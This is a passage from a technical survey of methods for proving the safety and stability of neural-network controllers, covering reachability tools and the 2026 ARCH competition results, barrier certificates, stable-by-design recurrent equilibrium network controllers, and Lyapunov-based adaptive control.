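The new factor stands for the position between the two lines, which the tool treats as free even though z determines it. Every unit that might switch adds such a factor, so the pendulum network with 128 hidden units could add up to 2,560 of them in 20 control periods. To keep the calculation manageable, tools regularly merge the less important generators into a box, which discards more of the links.

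Zonotopes are always convex, but a nonlinear plant can map a convex set of states to a nonconvex one. *Polynomial zonotopes* can represent nonconvex sets because they allow powers and products of the factors. For example, a polynomial zonotope can represent the curved arc of points (α, α²) exactly, while a zonotope can only enclose it in a wider region. Sums and products of polynomial zonotopes are also exact, so polynomial plant equations add no error of their own until the tool has to simplify the set.

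A *Taylor model* describes the current state as a polynomial in the starting state, plus an interval that covers the error. The polynomial comes from Taylor expansions of the functions in the equations. Replacing sin x by x − x³/6, for example, causes an error of at most |x|⁵/120. This bound is less than 0.0000001 for x between −0.1 and 0.1, but reaches 0.27 for x between −2 and 2. Doubling the width of the range multiplies it by 32. An enclosure that is slightly too wide at one step therefore causes a larger error at the next, which widens the enclosure further. This feedback can make the enclosure blow up within a few steps, even though every simulated trajectory is well behaved.

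The usual remedy is to split the starting set into small pieces and analyse each separately. As with the verifiers' boxes, the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

Xie and Alanwar instead replace the Taylor polynomials with Chebyshev polynomials. A Taylor polynomial is most accurate near one point, while a Chebyshev polynomial spreads its error over the whole interval. The difference is large for the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), whose Taylor series around zero converges only for |x| < π. On the interval from −4 to 4, the degree-10 Taylor polynomial is wrong by up to 3.46, although the sigmoid stays between 0 and 1. Raising the degree increases the error. The degree-10 Chebyshev polynomial is wrong by at most 0.00044. A steeper sigmoid has a proportionally shorter interval of convergence, so Taylor expansions do worst where a controller switches abruptly.

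Switching to Chebyshev polynomials, with no other change, moved some closed-loop requirements from "unknown" to proved. The switch makes no difference for polynomial plants, and for sines and exponentials it at most doubles the width a tool can handle. The proofs apply to a discrete-time version of the plant, and extending them to continuous motion requires an additional error term.

### The 2026 competition

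The yearly ARCH competition is the best available measure of what reachability tools can do with neural controllers. In 2026, as Sasaki and colleagues report, four tools worked on 12 benchmarks on the same hardware:

- CORA uses polynomial zonotopes.
- CROWN-Reach combines Taylor models of the plant with the linear bounds that α,β-CROWN computes for networks.
- JuliaReach combines Taylor models of the plant with zonotopes for the network.
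- immrax uses intervals and polytopes, and assumes that the network acts continuously instead of once per control period.

The table gives a selection of the results. A dash means that the report lists no result.

| Benchmark | States | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.5 s | proved, 0.1 s |
| Single pendulum | 2 | proved, 4.1 s | proved, 0.6 s | proved, 4.1 s | violated |
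| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | unknown | proved, 67 s | proved, 825 s | – |
| Navigation, ordinary controller | 4 | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | not proved | – |
| Navigation, controller trained on sets | 4 | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 7.6 s | proved, 33 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | unknown | – |
| Airplane | 12 | violated | violated | violated | – |
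| Cart and pole | 4 | proved from a smaller set, 227 s | unknown | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unknown | – | unknown | – |

Within a five-second horizon, the quadrotor has to climb to a height between 0.94 and 1.06 and stay there. Its network has three hidden layers of 64 units and updates its command every 0.1 seconds. CROWN-Reach took a hundred times as long as CORA because it split the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only when the starting ranges were a hundred times narrower. The quadrotor model has twelve states, more than any of the Lyapunov proofs described earlier could handle. But the task is also smaller, because the proof covers 50 control periods and only the position and velocity are uncertain at the start, while all six angles and rotation rates begin at exactly zero.

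The cart-and-pole problem shows how much the number of control periods matters. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds. It has eight seconds to balance the pole in the middle of the rail and must then hold it there for two more, which makes 500 periods. CORA could prove the requirement only after the starting range of each state variable was shrunk to 40% of its width, leaving less than 3% of the original volume. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the frequent control steps make the enclosures too loose.

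No tool has solved the docking case, although the plant is linear and the analysis covers only 40 periods. The spacecraft's speed must stay below a limit that rises with its distance from the target, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear requirement. The starting set also leaves very little margin. At its tightest corner, the speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so an enclosure 2% too wide already fails. JuliaReach proved the requirement in seven seconds when the starting velocities were halved, which raises the smallest initial margin from 0.007 to about 0.2. CORA's reachable set also exploded over time, although the simulations looked stable.

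All three tools that tried the airplane problem found a violation within seven seconds of computing. JuliaReach started from the highest permitted value of every variable, and the airplane drifted too far sideways within seven control periods. Of the double pendulum's two controllers, the one labelled "less robust" passed and the one labelled "more robust" failed, but the "more robust" controller had to meet a stricter requirement.

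#### Training on sets

The navigation benchmark compares two controllers that steer a robot around an obstacle. Both have two hidden layers of 64 units and were trained by reinforcement learning. One was trained on individual states, as usual. For the other, training replaced each state with a small set of states and adjusted the weights according to the network's outputs over the whole set. This probably discourages the network from amplifying small differences, which would also keep the enclosures small.

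CORA proved the requirement about 180 times faster for the controller trained on sets than for the ordinary controller, because the ordinary one required it to split the starting set repeatedly. The size of the benefit depends heavily on the tool. CROWN-Reach was only six times faster, and JuliaReach could not prove the ordinary controller safe. The benchmark also contains only one controller of each kind, and the competition did not compare how well the controllers perform in other respects.

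#### Continuous and sampled commands

Three tools proved that the single pendulum meets its requirement when the network updates its torque every 0.05 seconds. immrax, which lets the same network act continuously, found a violation. From the upper corner of the starting box, the pendulum has not come within one radian of the upright after half a second. With periodic updates, the pendulum probably gets there slightly sooner because, as it rises, the controller keeps applying the stronger torque it chose for a larger lean until the next update.

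A delay of a twentieth of a second is therefore enough to change whether the system is safe. Here the delay helps, but it could equally well hurt, so a proof for continuous commands does not guarantee that a machine that samples is safe unless it also bounds the effect of sampling.

#### Progress and size limits

The benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and the set of proved, violated and unknown cases hardly changed. The main improvement was speed. JuliaReach took 14 minutes instead of 40 on the double pendulum after its developers rewrote the libraries for Taylor models.

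No controller in the competition has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. Some controllers on real machines are no larger. The Delft racing drone's network has 192 hidden units, as many as the benchmark quadrotor's. But the drone's network issues 500 commands per second, so five seconds of flight contain 2,500 control periods, compared with 50 in the benchmark, and its state estimate comes from a camera. For such a machine, the number of control periods to analyze and the difficulty of modeling the sensors seem to be bigger obstacles than the number of neurons.

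### Barrier certificates

*Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, notes that approximation errors in reachability analysis compound from step to step, which confines reachability tools to finite time horizons. More computing time does not remove this limit. A barrier certificate avoids it because the method does not require computing the system's trajectories. Zhi, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Formal Verification of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Proof Certificates*, describe a barrier certificate as a way of partitioning the state space so that trajectories from the safe part cannot reach the unsafe part.

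In continuous time, the certificate is a differentiable function B of the state that satisfies three conditions:

- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state.
- B′(x) < 0 at every state where B(x) = 0, where B′ = ∇B(x) · f(x, u(x)) is the rate of change of B along the motion.

A trajectory from a starting state to an unsafe one would have to take B from zero or below to a positive value. B would have to be rising or level as it left zero, but the last condition requires it to be falling there. So no trajectory from a starting state can reach an unsafe one, however long it runs.

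The earlier bound on the pendulum's lean under the linear law is a proof of this kind. The barrier function is B = V − 1.86, where 1.86 is the limit on V over the starting box, and the unsafe states are those in which the pendulum leans 1.32 radians or more.

A barrier function has to fall only on its boundary, not throughout a region as a Lyapunov function does, so it can be used for plants that never settle, such as a vehicle that keeps circling. But the barrier conditions set no time limit, so the function B above cannot be used to prove that the pendulum meets its half-second deadline.

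In discrete time, the state can jump across the boundary without landing on it, so checking only the states where B = 0 is not enough. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) uses a condition that prevents B from rising from one step to the next. The condition has to hold over a whole region, which makes the check larger.

### Training and checking a neural barrier function

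There is no general method for finding B for a nonlinear plant. If the equations are polynomial, engineers can use sum-of-squares programming to search for a polynomial B. Otherwise, they often train a neural network to serve as B, with a loss that penalises violations of the three conditions at sampled states.

Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, train a network in two phases. The network first learns to separate safe from unsafe states, and they then gradually add the condition on its rate of change. Their control barrier functions, which safety filters also use, require only that some permitted command keep the state on the safe side. To verify a particular neural controller, an engineer would put that controller's command into the condition.

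A trained candidate can still fail the barrier conditions between the sampled points. In *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) checked 24 candidates on four plants and found that seven were invalid. Their method is designed for ReLU networks, where B has kinks at which its slope is undefined. They prove that checking each linear piece of B that the boundary passes through, using that piece's own slope, is enough.

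The program finds the first of those pieces by picking one state on each side of the boundary and repeatedly halving the segment between them until it reaches a piece that contains part of the boundary. It then moves to neighbouring pieces until it has covered the whole boundary, provided the boundary is connected. The number of pieces grows quickly with the number of states and the size of the network, as these times show.

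| States | Hidden units in B | Time to reach a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96 + 96 | 13 minutes |
| 3 | 96 + 96 | 5.5 hours |
| 4 | 24 + 24 | 6.3 hours |
| 6 | 12 + 12 | 8.6 hours |

Instead of listing the pieces, Vertovec and colleagues compute linear bounds on B, its slope and the plant's equations over small regions, and split any region where the bounds are too loose. Their method verified two networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, in 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal took 11 and 30 minutes. It also took 145 seconds to verify a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units, on which dReal ran out of time. The hardest case required three million regions and 36 minutes.

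### Zero loss as a proof

Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, merge training with verification. Instead of sampling states, their program pushes entire sets through the network B as zonotopes. The loss has three parts:

- For the unsafe set, the program computes a lower bound on B and penalises it unless it is above zero.
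- For the starting set, it computes an upper bound on B and penalises any value above zero.
- For the boundary, it computes an upper bound on B′ and penalises it unless it is below zero.

The boundary, where B equals zero, moves whenever the weights change, so the program has to locate it again in every round. It splits the state space, discards the parts where B provably has no zero, and encloses what remains in a collection of zonotopes. All the bounds are sound, so once the loss reaches zero, B is a valid barrier function and no separate check is needed.

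The method succeeded on all 13 test plants, which had between two and nine states, in each of ten runs with different random starting weights. Average times ranged from half a second to 19 seconds. On a linear plant with eight states, the method took 1.0 second, while FOSSIL, an older tool that alternates between training and checking, took 47.7 seconds and succeeded in eight of ten runs. With nine states, the method took 1.1 seconds and FOSSIL took 1.6. Kranzlmüller and colleagues call FOSSIL consistently slower, but in their measurements it was faster on four of the 13 plants. On one of these, which has an exponential term, FOSSIL took 0.1 seconds and the method took 19.

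Each of these plants is a fixed system x′ = f(x) with no neural controller, and most are much simpler than a drone. With a controller in the loop, the program would also have to enclose the controller's commands on every piece of the boundary, which would loosen the bound on B′. The barrier networks are also tiny. For a four-state linear plant, a single linear layer was enough, so the boundary is flat, and training took 0.6 seconds. A network with two hidden layers of five units took 99 seconds on the same plant and succeeded in only four of ten runs. The speed on nine states is therefore better evidence that those plants need only simple barriers than that the method is fast on nine-state plants in general.

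The check is easier for monotone plants, in which raising any entry of the state never lowers any entry later. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) shows that barrier certificates for such plants inherit this ordering, so a finite number of checks along the boundary can replace a search over the whole boundary. The stabilised pendulum is not monotone, because a larger lean makes the controller reduce the velocity.

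### Horizon, dimension and conservatism

Reachable sets can prove requirements with deadlines, but only up to the time at which the analysis stops, while barrier functions cover unlimited time but cannot prove that a deadline is met. If the enclosure of the reachable states at some moment lies entirely inside a set that a barrier or Lyapunov function has shown to be invariant and safe, the reachable sets cover the time before that moment and the function covers everything after it. Both proofs must then make the same assumption about how often the network updates its command.

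*Vancomycert* describes another way to prove safety over unlimited time, called VerSAILLE. An engineer first proves which commands are safe in each state, without involving a network. If a verifier then shows that the network always outputs one of the commands proven safe for the current state, the safety proof also covers the network, and nobody needs to compute a reachable set. Its developers demonstrated it on aircraft collision avoidance, but the method requires someone to have found the safe commands by other means.

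The computation needed for reachability analysis depends mainly on the size of the starting set and the number of control periods. A plant with twelve states, such as the quadrotor, can be manageable if it starts in a small set. However small the starting set is, a barrier function must satisfy its condition on an entire surface, which has eleven dimensions for the quadrotor. Barrier functions become more attractive for large starting sets, because a reachability tool must split those sets into many pieces.

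Computed reachable sets become more conservative over time, so a long horizon can leave a safe loop with the answer "unknown". A barrier proof accumulates no error, but it can still fail because its condition applies to every state on the boundary, including states the loop could never reach from the starting set. If the states the loop visits are far from the unsafe ones, the designer can place the boundary where the condition is easy to meet. When the gap is narrow, as in the docking case, B has to follow the edge of the unsafe set closely, which may take a larger network.

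A new obstacle also affects the methods differently. Reachable sets do not depend on which states are unsafe, so an engineer can keep the old enclosures and check whether they touch the obstacle. A barrier function becomes invalid if it is zero or negative anywhere in the newly unsafe region, even if no trajectory goes there. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* therefore starts from a certificate that was valid in the original environment and repairs it locally, without changing the controller.

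## Controllers designed so that stability holds without checking the weights

Most of the proofs so far apply to one set of weights, so an engineer who retrains the network has to repeat the check. Control theory offers two ways to avoid this. Structural designs guarantee stability for any weights, so engineers can train the network for performance alone. Adaptive designs change the weights while the machine is running, using an update rule derived from a Lyapunov function.

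### The small-gain theorem

The simplest structural design limits how strongly the controller can react. Let ‖x‖ be the size of a whole signal, meaning the square root of the sum of |x(k)|² over all steps. The gain of a system is the largest ratio of the size of its output to the size of its input. Suppose the plant has gain γ_P, the controller has gain γ_K, and a disturbance d adds to the command. Then

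‖x‖ ≤ γ_P(‖u‖ + ‖d‖),  ‖u‖ ≤ γ_K‖x‖.

Putting the second inequality into the first and collecting the terms in ‖x‖ gives

‖x‖ ≤ γ_P‖d‖ / (1 − γ_Pγ_K), provided that γ_Pγ_K < 1.

A disturbance of finite size therefore produces a state signal of finite size, so the state dies away. (A careful proof first sums only up to a finite step, to avoid subtracting infinities.) George Zames proved this small-gain theorem in 1966.

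For the plant x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + u(k) + d(k), a constant input of 1 drives the state from 0 to 2, and no input of magnitude 1 or less drives it further, so the plant's gain is 2. Any controller with a gain below 0.5 keeps the loop stable. A network that outputs zero at x = 0 meets this limit if the product of its weight matrices' spectral norms (the most each matrix can stretch a vector) is less than 0.5. A training program can ensure this by rescaling the matrices after every update.

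With a controller gain of 0.4, the theorem limits the state signal to ten times the size of the disturbance. The law u = 0.4x, which pushes the state away from zero, reaches that limit. Because gain has no sign, the theorem restricts helpful corrections as severely as harmful ones. The law u = −0.5x would bring the state to zero in one step, but it fails the theorem's condition. The law u = −Kx stabilises this plant for every K between −0.5 and 1.5, and the theorem covers only half of that range. If a plant is unstable without control, its gain is infinite and the theorem covers no controller.

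### Reacting only to surprises

A different input to the network removes most of this restriction. Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate (2024), in *Learning to Boost the Performance of Stable Nonlinear Systems*, put a model f of the plant inside the controller and subtract its prediction from the measured state:

ŵ(k) = x(k) − f(x(k−1), u(k−1)),
u(k) = M(ŵ(k), ŵ(k−1), …, ŵ(0)).

Here M is the learned part, which may have memory. If the model is exact, the prediction already includes the full effect of the last command, so ŵ is the disturbance that has just acted on the plant. M's output therefore cannot affect its input, so M cannot create an unstable loop.

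In the example, suppose a disturbance pushes the state from 0 to 1. With M(ŵ) = −0.5ŵ, the next state is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which is the one-step correction that the small-gain test rejected. With M(ŵ) = −50ŵ, the next state is 0.5 − 50 = −49.5. The model predicts that jump, so ŵ returns to zero, the command stops and the state halves at every later step. The loop is therefore stable even though the controller performs terribly.

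The theorem requires the plant to be stable, meaning that disturbances and commands of finite size produce a state signal of finite size. Any M that also turns finite-size inputs into finite-size outputs then gives a stable loop. The starting state counts as the disturbance at step zero, so the theorem also covers recovery from any starting state.

The converse holds as well: every controller that keeps the plant stable has this form. To find the right M, one records how the wanted controller's commands depend on past disturbances. For u = −x in the example, the state is a fading sum of past disturbances, and

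u(k) = −ŵ(k) + 0.5ŵ(k−1) − 0.25ŵ(k−2) + …

This M needs a memory, although the original law had none.

In 1976, Dante Youla and co-authors found such a description of all stabilising linear controllers for linear plants. Engineers call the free part M the Youla parameter. An unstable plant first needs a base controller that stabilises it, and the learned commands are added to the base controller's. Furieri and colleagues warn that if the base controller can turn a finite signal into an infinite one, some stabilising controllers may no longer correspond to a stable M.

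### A recurrent network that is stable for any weights

A computer can't search over every possible M, so training needs a flexible family with a finite number of weights, all of whose members are stable. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, provide one. A recurrent equilibrium network (REN) has an internal state q, an input s and an output v:

q(k+1) = Aq(k) + B₁z(k) + B₂s(k) + b₁
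z(k) = σ(C₁q(k) + D₁₁z(k) + D₁₂s(k) + b₂)
v(k) = C₂q(k) + D₂₁z(k) + D₂₂s(k) + b₃

In a controller, s is the surprise ŵ and v is the command. The units' outputs z appear on both sides of the second equation, so the computer generally has to solve for them at every step. If D₁₁ has nonzero entries only below its diagonal, each unit depends only on earlier ones and the computer can evaluate them in order. Ordinary deep feedforward networks are a special case of networks with this form of D₁₁.

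Revay and colleagues make the network contracting, which means that the states of two copies given the same input converge exponentially. The proof combines a quadratic function of the difference between the states with bounds on the slope of each unit's activation function, as in the quadratic-constraint proofs for trained networks. The states converge if a matrix H, which contains the weights, is positive definite.

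Revay and colleagues reverse the usual order of choosing the weights and then checking H. The training program adjusts an unrestricted matrix X, sets H = XᵀX + εI for a small positive ε, and computes the network's weights from the blocks of H. H is positive definite for every X, so the network is always contracting.

The idea is easiest to see with one internal state and no units, where the only question is whether the factor a in q(k+1) = aq(k) lies between −1 and 1. The matrix X then has four entries, and the recipe gives

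a = 2(X₁₁X₁₂ + X₂₁X₂₂) / (X₁₁² + X₁₂² + X₂₁² + X₂₂² + 2ε).

Twice the product of two numbers never exceeds the sum of their squares, so a always lies between −1 and 1. For example, the entries 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a = 0.93. Gradient descent can change the four entries without restriction and can reach any value of a strictly between −1 and 1.

A similar method also imposes a chosen limit on the network's Lipschitz constant, defined here as the largest ratio of the change in its whole output signal to the change in its input signal. Revay and colleagues measured the loss in performance from such a limit by training RENs with about 118,000 parameters to predict vibrations in an F-16 fighter.

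| Limit on the Lipschitz constant | Largest sensitivity found by search | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| None | 91.0 | 16.2% |

In the networks with tight limits, the true sensitivity was close to the guaranteed limit. Tightening that limit from 40 to 10 raised the error by half.

In a control example with a linear plant and a command limit of 5, a REN corrected small disturbances aggressively and large ones more gently. A linear controller's response is proportional to the disturbance, so limiting its response to large disturbances also made it slow to correct small ones.

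Solving for z slows large RENs down. *R2DN* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2025) replaces that step with an ordinary deep network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1, which makes training and use up to ten times faster with similar performance. *Free Parametrization of L_2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control* (Zakwan, Massai and colleagues, 2026) builds a gain limit into structured state-space models, another kind of recurrent network, and uses them to keep mobile robots in formation.

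### Can training reach every stabilising controller?

The theorem of Furieri and colleagues covers every stabilising controller only if M can be any stable system. RENs can approximate every contracting system with a finite Lipschitz constant. When Furieri and colleagues wrote, it was an open question whether RENs can also approximate every M that is stable in the theorem's wider sense.

The answer also depends on what the controller can measure. *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies loops in which an observer estimates the state and the REN receives the difference between actual and predicted measurements. The closed loop must be contracting and have a finite Lipschitz constant, so that small changes in the disturbances have only small effects. For linear plants, and for nonlinear plants whose full state is measured, the scheme produces all such loops and no others.

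With a nonlinear plant and an observer, a disturbance can destroy contraction. In the counterexample of Barbara and colleagues, the plant is x(k+1) = 0.5|x(k)| + u(k) + w(k), the observer runs the same equation without w, and the learned part is

u = min(2.5 − 5(x − x̂), 0).

Each component is contracting on its own, but the absolute value makes the observer's error depend on the estimate x̂, and therefore on earlier commands. This restores the loop that the scheme was meant to break. Under a constant disturbance of 2, two starting states lead to motions that never converge. The motions do stay bounded, within a distance proportional to the largest disturbance, and Barbara and colleagues prove that this weaker property holds in general.

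All these results need a base controller that works from every starting state, which engineers rarely have for a strongly nonlinear machine. Furieri (2026), in *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers*, needs only a linear law u = Kx that stabilises the plant's linear approximation. The controller simulates a copy x̂ of the state so that the error x − x̂ decays at a rate that doesn't depend on the command. The learned part has stable dynamics of its own, and its influence on the loop fades near the equilibrium.

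Every smooth state-feedback controller that makes the equilibrium locally exponentially stable, including controllers with memory, has this form. The theorem does not establish how large the region of attraction is, and neither do the guarantees for the earlier memoryless architectures with a built-in linear regulator.

Furieri tested the design on a simulated cart and pendulum that had to avoid two obstacles, training three controllers of about 7,300 parameters each from five random seeds. The stable design reached a low loss fastest. An ordinary feedforward network added to the same linear law became unstable and failed in one run, and its loss rose sharply in two others. A recurrent network without the stability guarantee eventually did about as well as the stable design.

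### When the model is wrong

When the model is inexact, the network's commands affect its own input. Suppose the motor in the earlier example is 10% stronger than the model assumes, so the plant is x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + 1.1u(k) + w(k). The surprise is then w(k) plus a tenth of the previous command. With M(ŵ) = −50ŵ, each command is minus five times the last one, apart from its response to w, and the terrible but stable controller becomes unstable.

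Furieri and colleagues use the small-gain argument to find a safe limit on M:

γ(M) < 1 / (γ(Δ)(γ(F) + 1)),

where γ(Δ) is the gain of the model error and γ(F) the gain of the real plant. Here they are 0.1 and 2.2, so M may have a gain of up to 3.1. (If M is just a fixed multiplier, the true limit is 10.) The ordinary small-gain theorem would limit the whole controller to a gain of 0.45. With a model error of 1% the limit rises to 33, and it disappears altogether as the error goes to zero.

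The formula depends on a bound on γ(Δ), which Furieri and colleagues call cumbersome to compute for a general nonlinear plant. In their simulations, two vehicles had to reach their targets without hitting each other or two obstacles. A small REN, with eight internal states and eight units, learned to do this from 100 starting positions. The vehicles still reached their targets when they were 10% heavier or lighter than the model assumed, and when training stopped a quarter of the way through. But the team did not compute the gain bound for the changed masses, so those runs do not prove that the vehicles remain stable at those masses.

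Barbara and colleagues used a linearised cart balancing a ten-metre pole, a plant whose gain is easier to compute. The pole's mass could be anything from 0.14 to 0.35 kilograms. Their limited REN stayed stable and close to the best possible cost across the whole range. A network without the guarantee did well over most of the range but diverged for the lightest poles. The divergence appeared only after the length of time used in training, so training had not penalised it.

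In a comparison, a gain-limited recurrent equilibrium network (REN) received the raw measurements instead of the prediction errors. Measurements respond strongly to the controller's own commands, so the small-gain theorem required a much lower limit on the REN's gain. Under the published settings, the REN that received prediction errors could have a gain about 230 times higher, and it performed far better.

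### The same design on a drone

In *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees*, Pries and Ryll (2025) added a REN with 256 units to a conventional quadrotor controller. They trained the REN on 100,000 simulated trajectories and compared the combined controller with the conventional controller alone and with nonlinear MPC. The table shows how often each controller crashed in simulation on 30 trajectories.

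| Change from the training model | Conventional | MPC | With REN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass 30% lower | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Mass 30% higher | 7% | 10% | 0% |
| External force of 15 newtons | 7% | 27% | 3% |

The force is about twice the drone's weight. The controller with the REN took 0.58 milliseconds to compute each command, while MPC took about three. In strong wind, it also flew a real drone along a racing course more accurately than the other two controllers. MPC was still more accurate on two of three trajectories that demanded more thrust than the motors could deliver.

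Pries and Ryll describe the stability guarantee as universal, but their detailed argument assumes an exact model and a conventional controller that already makes the loop contracting. For an inexact model, they say that the REN's Lipschitz constant needs a limit but do not derive one. The crash rates therefore come from tests under conditions the proof does not cover, and 30 runs without a crash are still consistent with a crash rate of up to 9.5%.

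### Limits on commands and states

A stable controller can still drive a vehicle into a wall. When Furieri and colleagues set a limit of 0.1 on how far vehicles could overshoot their targets, the trained controller exceeded it 67% of the time. Adding a penalty for violations reduced this to 5%, but the penalty doesn't guarantee that the controller will stay within the limit.

Motor limits cause a related problem, because the base controller may need all the available torque to keep the plant stable. *Learning stabilising policies for constrained nonlinear systems* (2025) reserves part of the command range for the network and designs the base controller to satisfy all constraints whatever the network does within that part. Reserving more for the network generally improves performance but shrinks the set of states for which the guarantee holds, possibly until the set is too small to use.

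*MAD* (Furieri, Shenoy and colleagues, 2025) reduces the need for a model. A stable system sets the magnitude of the command, and an unrestricted network sets its direction based on the state. To guarantee that the loop stays stable, the designer needs to know only that the plant is stable on its own. Where a model is needed, *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) reverses the Youla construction to describe all the plants that a given controller stabilises. An engineer can then fit a model to data from a working machine, considering only models that the machine's present controller would stabilise.

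### Weights that change during operation

Adaptive control is used when part of the plant's equation is unknown. Narendra and Parthasarathy proposed neural networks for identifying and controlling such plants in 1990, and supported the idea mainly with simulations. In 1992 Sanner and Slotine proved stability for a network of Gaussian units in which only the output weights adapt. Later in the decade Lewis and co-authors extended the proofs to robot arms and to networks that adapt both layers, with no training beforehand.

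The basic update law takes only a few lines to derive. Let the plant be x′ = f(x) + u with f unknown, and let the target be a moving point r(t). The network estimates f as Ŵᵀφ(x), where φ is a fixed list of functions and Ŵ contains the adjustable output weights. Assume for now that some ideal weights W reproduce f exactly. With tracking error e = x − r, the controller uses

u = r′ − ke − Ŵᵀφ(x),

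which cancels the estimated f and pulls the error towards zero. Writing W̃ = W − Ŵ for the error in the weights, the closed loop becomes

e′ = −ke + W̃ᵀφ(x).

Now take a Lyapunov function that includes both errors:

V = e²/2 + |W̃|²/(2γ),
V′ = −ke² + W̃ᵀ(φ(x)e − Ŵ′/γ).

The last term contains the unknown W̃, so nobody can calculate it. But the designer is free to choose Ŵ′, and the choice

Ŵ′ = γφ(x)e

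makes the bracket zero. What remains is V′ = −ke², so V never rises. The total of e² over all time is then at most V(0)/k, and since e cannot change arbitrarily fast, it must converge to zero.

The weights Ŵ need not converge to W, because the controller only has to cancel f along the path the machine follows. If φ is the constant 1, Ŵ is the accumulated tracking error multiplied by γ, which is the integral term of an ordinary industrial controller.

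### Why the error stays bounded but may not vanish

A real network leaves some approximation error, f(x) = Wᵀφ(x) + ε(x), with |ε| at most ε̄ in the region where the machine operates. The same calculation now gives

V′ = −ke² + eε ≤ −|e|(k|e| − ε̄).

V is certain to fall only while |e| exceeds ε̄/k. Closer in, the approximation error can push the state away again.

For example, this can go on forever in a network with a single constant function, φ = 1. Let k = 2 and γ = 10, and suppose that ε oscillates between −0.1 and 0.1 as the target moves. At the worst frequency, about one cycle every two seconds, the tracking error settles into a permanent oscillation between −0.05 and 0.05, an amplitude of exactly ε̄/k. The weight keeps adjusting but cannot cancel the error. Doubling k only halves the amplitude.

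There is a second problem. While |e| is below ε̄/k, V may rise, so the proof no longer stops the weights from drifting without limit. Designers therefore add a leak that pulls them back towards zero:

Ŵ′ = γ(φ(x)e − λŴ).

If the ideal weights satisfy |W| ≤ W_max, completing the squares gives

V′ ≤ −cV + b,  c = min(k, γλ),  b = ε̄²/(2k) + λW_max²/2.

V therefore falls until it is near or below b/c, and |e| ends up at most about √(2b/c). Control theorists call this uniform ultimate boundedness. The bound can be very loose. With f = 1, φ = 1, λ = 0.01 and the same k and γ, it is 0.32, while the actual error settles at 0.0098. That error comes entirely from the leak, since this network could represent f perfectly.

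The error e can still converge to zero if the command also includes −k_s sign(e), with k_s at least ε̄. This adds −k_s|e| to V′, which outweighs the approximation error. But the command jumps by 2k_s whenever e changes sign, and with a sampled controller these jumps can become constant chattering. A strong enough switching term could outweigh all of f without a network, but adding the network means it only has to outweigh the approximation error ε.

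### Adapting every layer of a deep network

In a deep network, the outputs of the inner layers pass through activations, so the network's output is not a weighted sum of fixed functions and the cancellation above fails. According to *Simultaneous Online System Identification and Control* (2023), earlier deep controllers avoided this problem by adapting only the output layer in real time and retraining the inner layers in batches.

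Newer methods adapt all layers by approximating the network near its present weights θ̂. If Φ(x, θ) is the network's output and θ the ideal weights, then

Φ(x, θ) − Φ(x, θ̂) = J(x, θ̂)(θ − θ̂) + R,

where J contains the slopes of the output with respect to every weight, which backpropagation already computes. J takes the place of φ in the update law:

θ̂′ = γJ(x, θ̂)ᵀe.

The remainder R joins ε as an error that the controller must tolerate. R can be large when the weights are far from ideal, so the proof needs a bound on the weights. *System Identification and Control Using Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks without Persistent Excitation* (2025) uses a leak and a projection, which stops any update that would take the weights outside a chosen set. Its update law also learns from stored measurements as well as current ones, which helps the network become a better model of the plant.

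Patil, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-Based Deep Residual Neural Network (ResNet) Adaptive Control*, derived the first such law for residual networks, in which connections skip over layers. They proved that the tracking error converges to zero, and in randomised simulations tracking was 64% better than with a fully connected deep network. The controller in *Lyapunov-Based Dropout Deep Neural Network (Lb-DDNN) Controller*, by Akbari, Griffis and colleagues (2023), randomly switches off some weights during adaptation to prevent overfitting. In simulation, this reduced the tracking error by 38%, the error in approximating the unknown function by 54% and the control effort by 50%, compared with the same kind of controller without dropout. Both studies compare one adaptive network with another, so they don't show how much either design improves on a simpler adaptive controller.

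The stability guarantee is weaker when the system is subject to random disturbances. *Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks for Adaptive Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (Akbari, Nino and colleagues, 2024) proves that the tracking error stays bounded with a certain probability. *LyLA-Therm* (2025) reaches a similar result for a weight-update law that adds noise to the weights to search for better values and reduces the noise as learning progresses. *Lyapunov-based Adaptive Transformer (LyAT) for Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2025) extends the approach to transformers, the type of network used in large language models.

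### What the adaptive proof assumes

For the derivation, the designer must know how the command enters the equations. For the inverted pendulum, the unknown gravity term 2 sin x₁ and the torque term 8T appear in the same equation, so the torque can cancel gravity if the designer knows the factor 8 or a good bound on it. A cart that balances a pole has one motor but two coupled motions, so there may be no command that directly cancels an unknown force on the pole.

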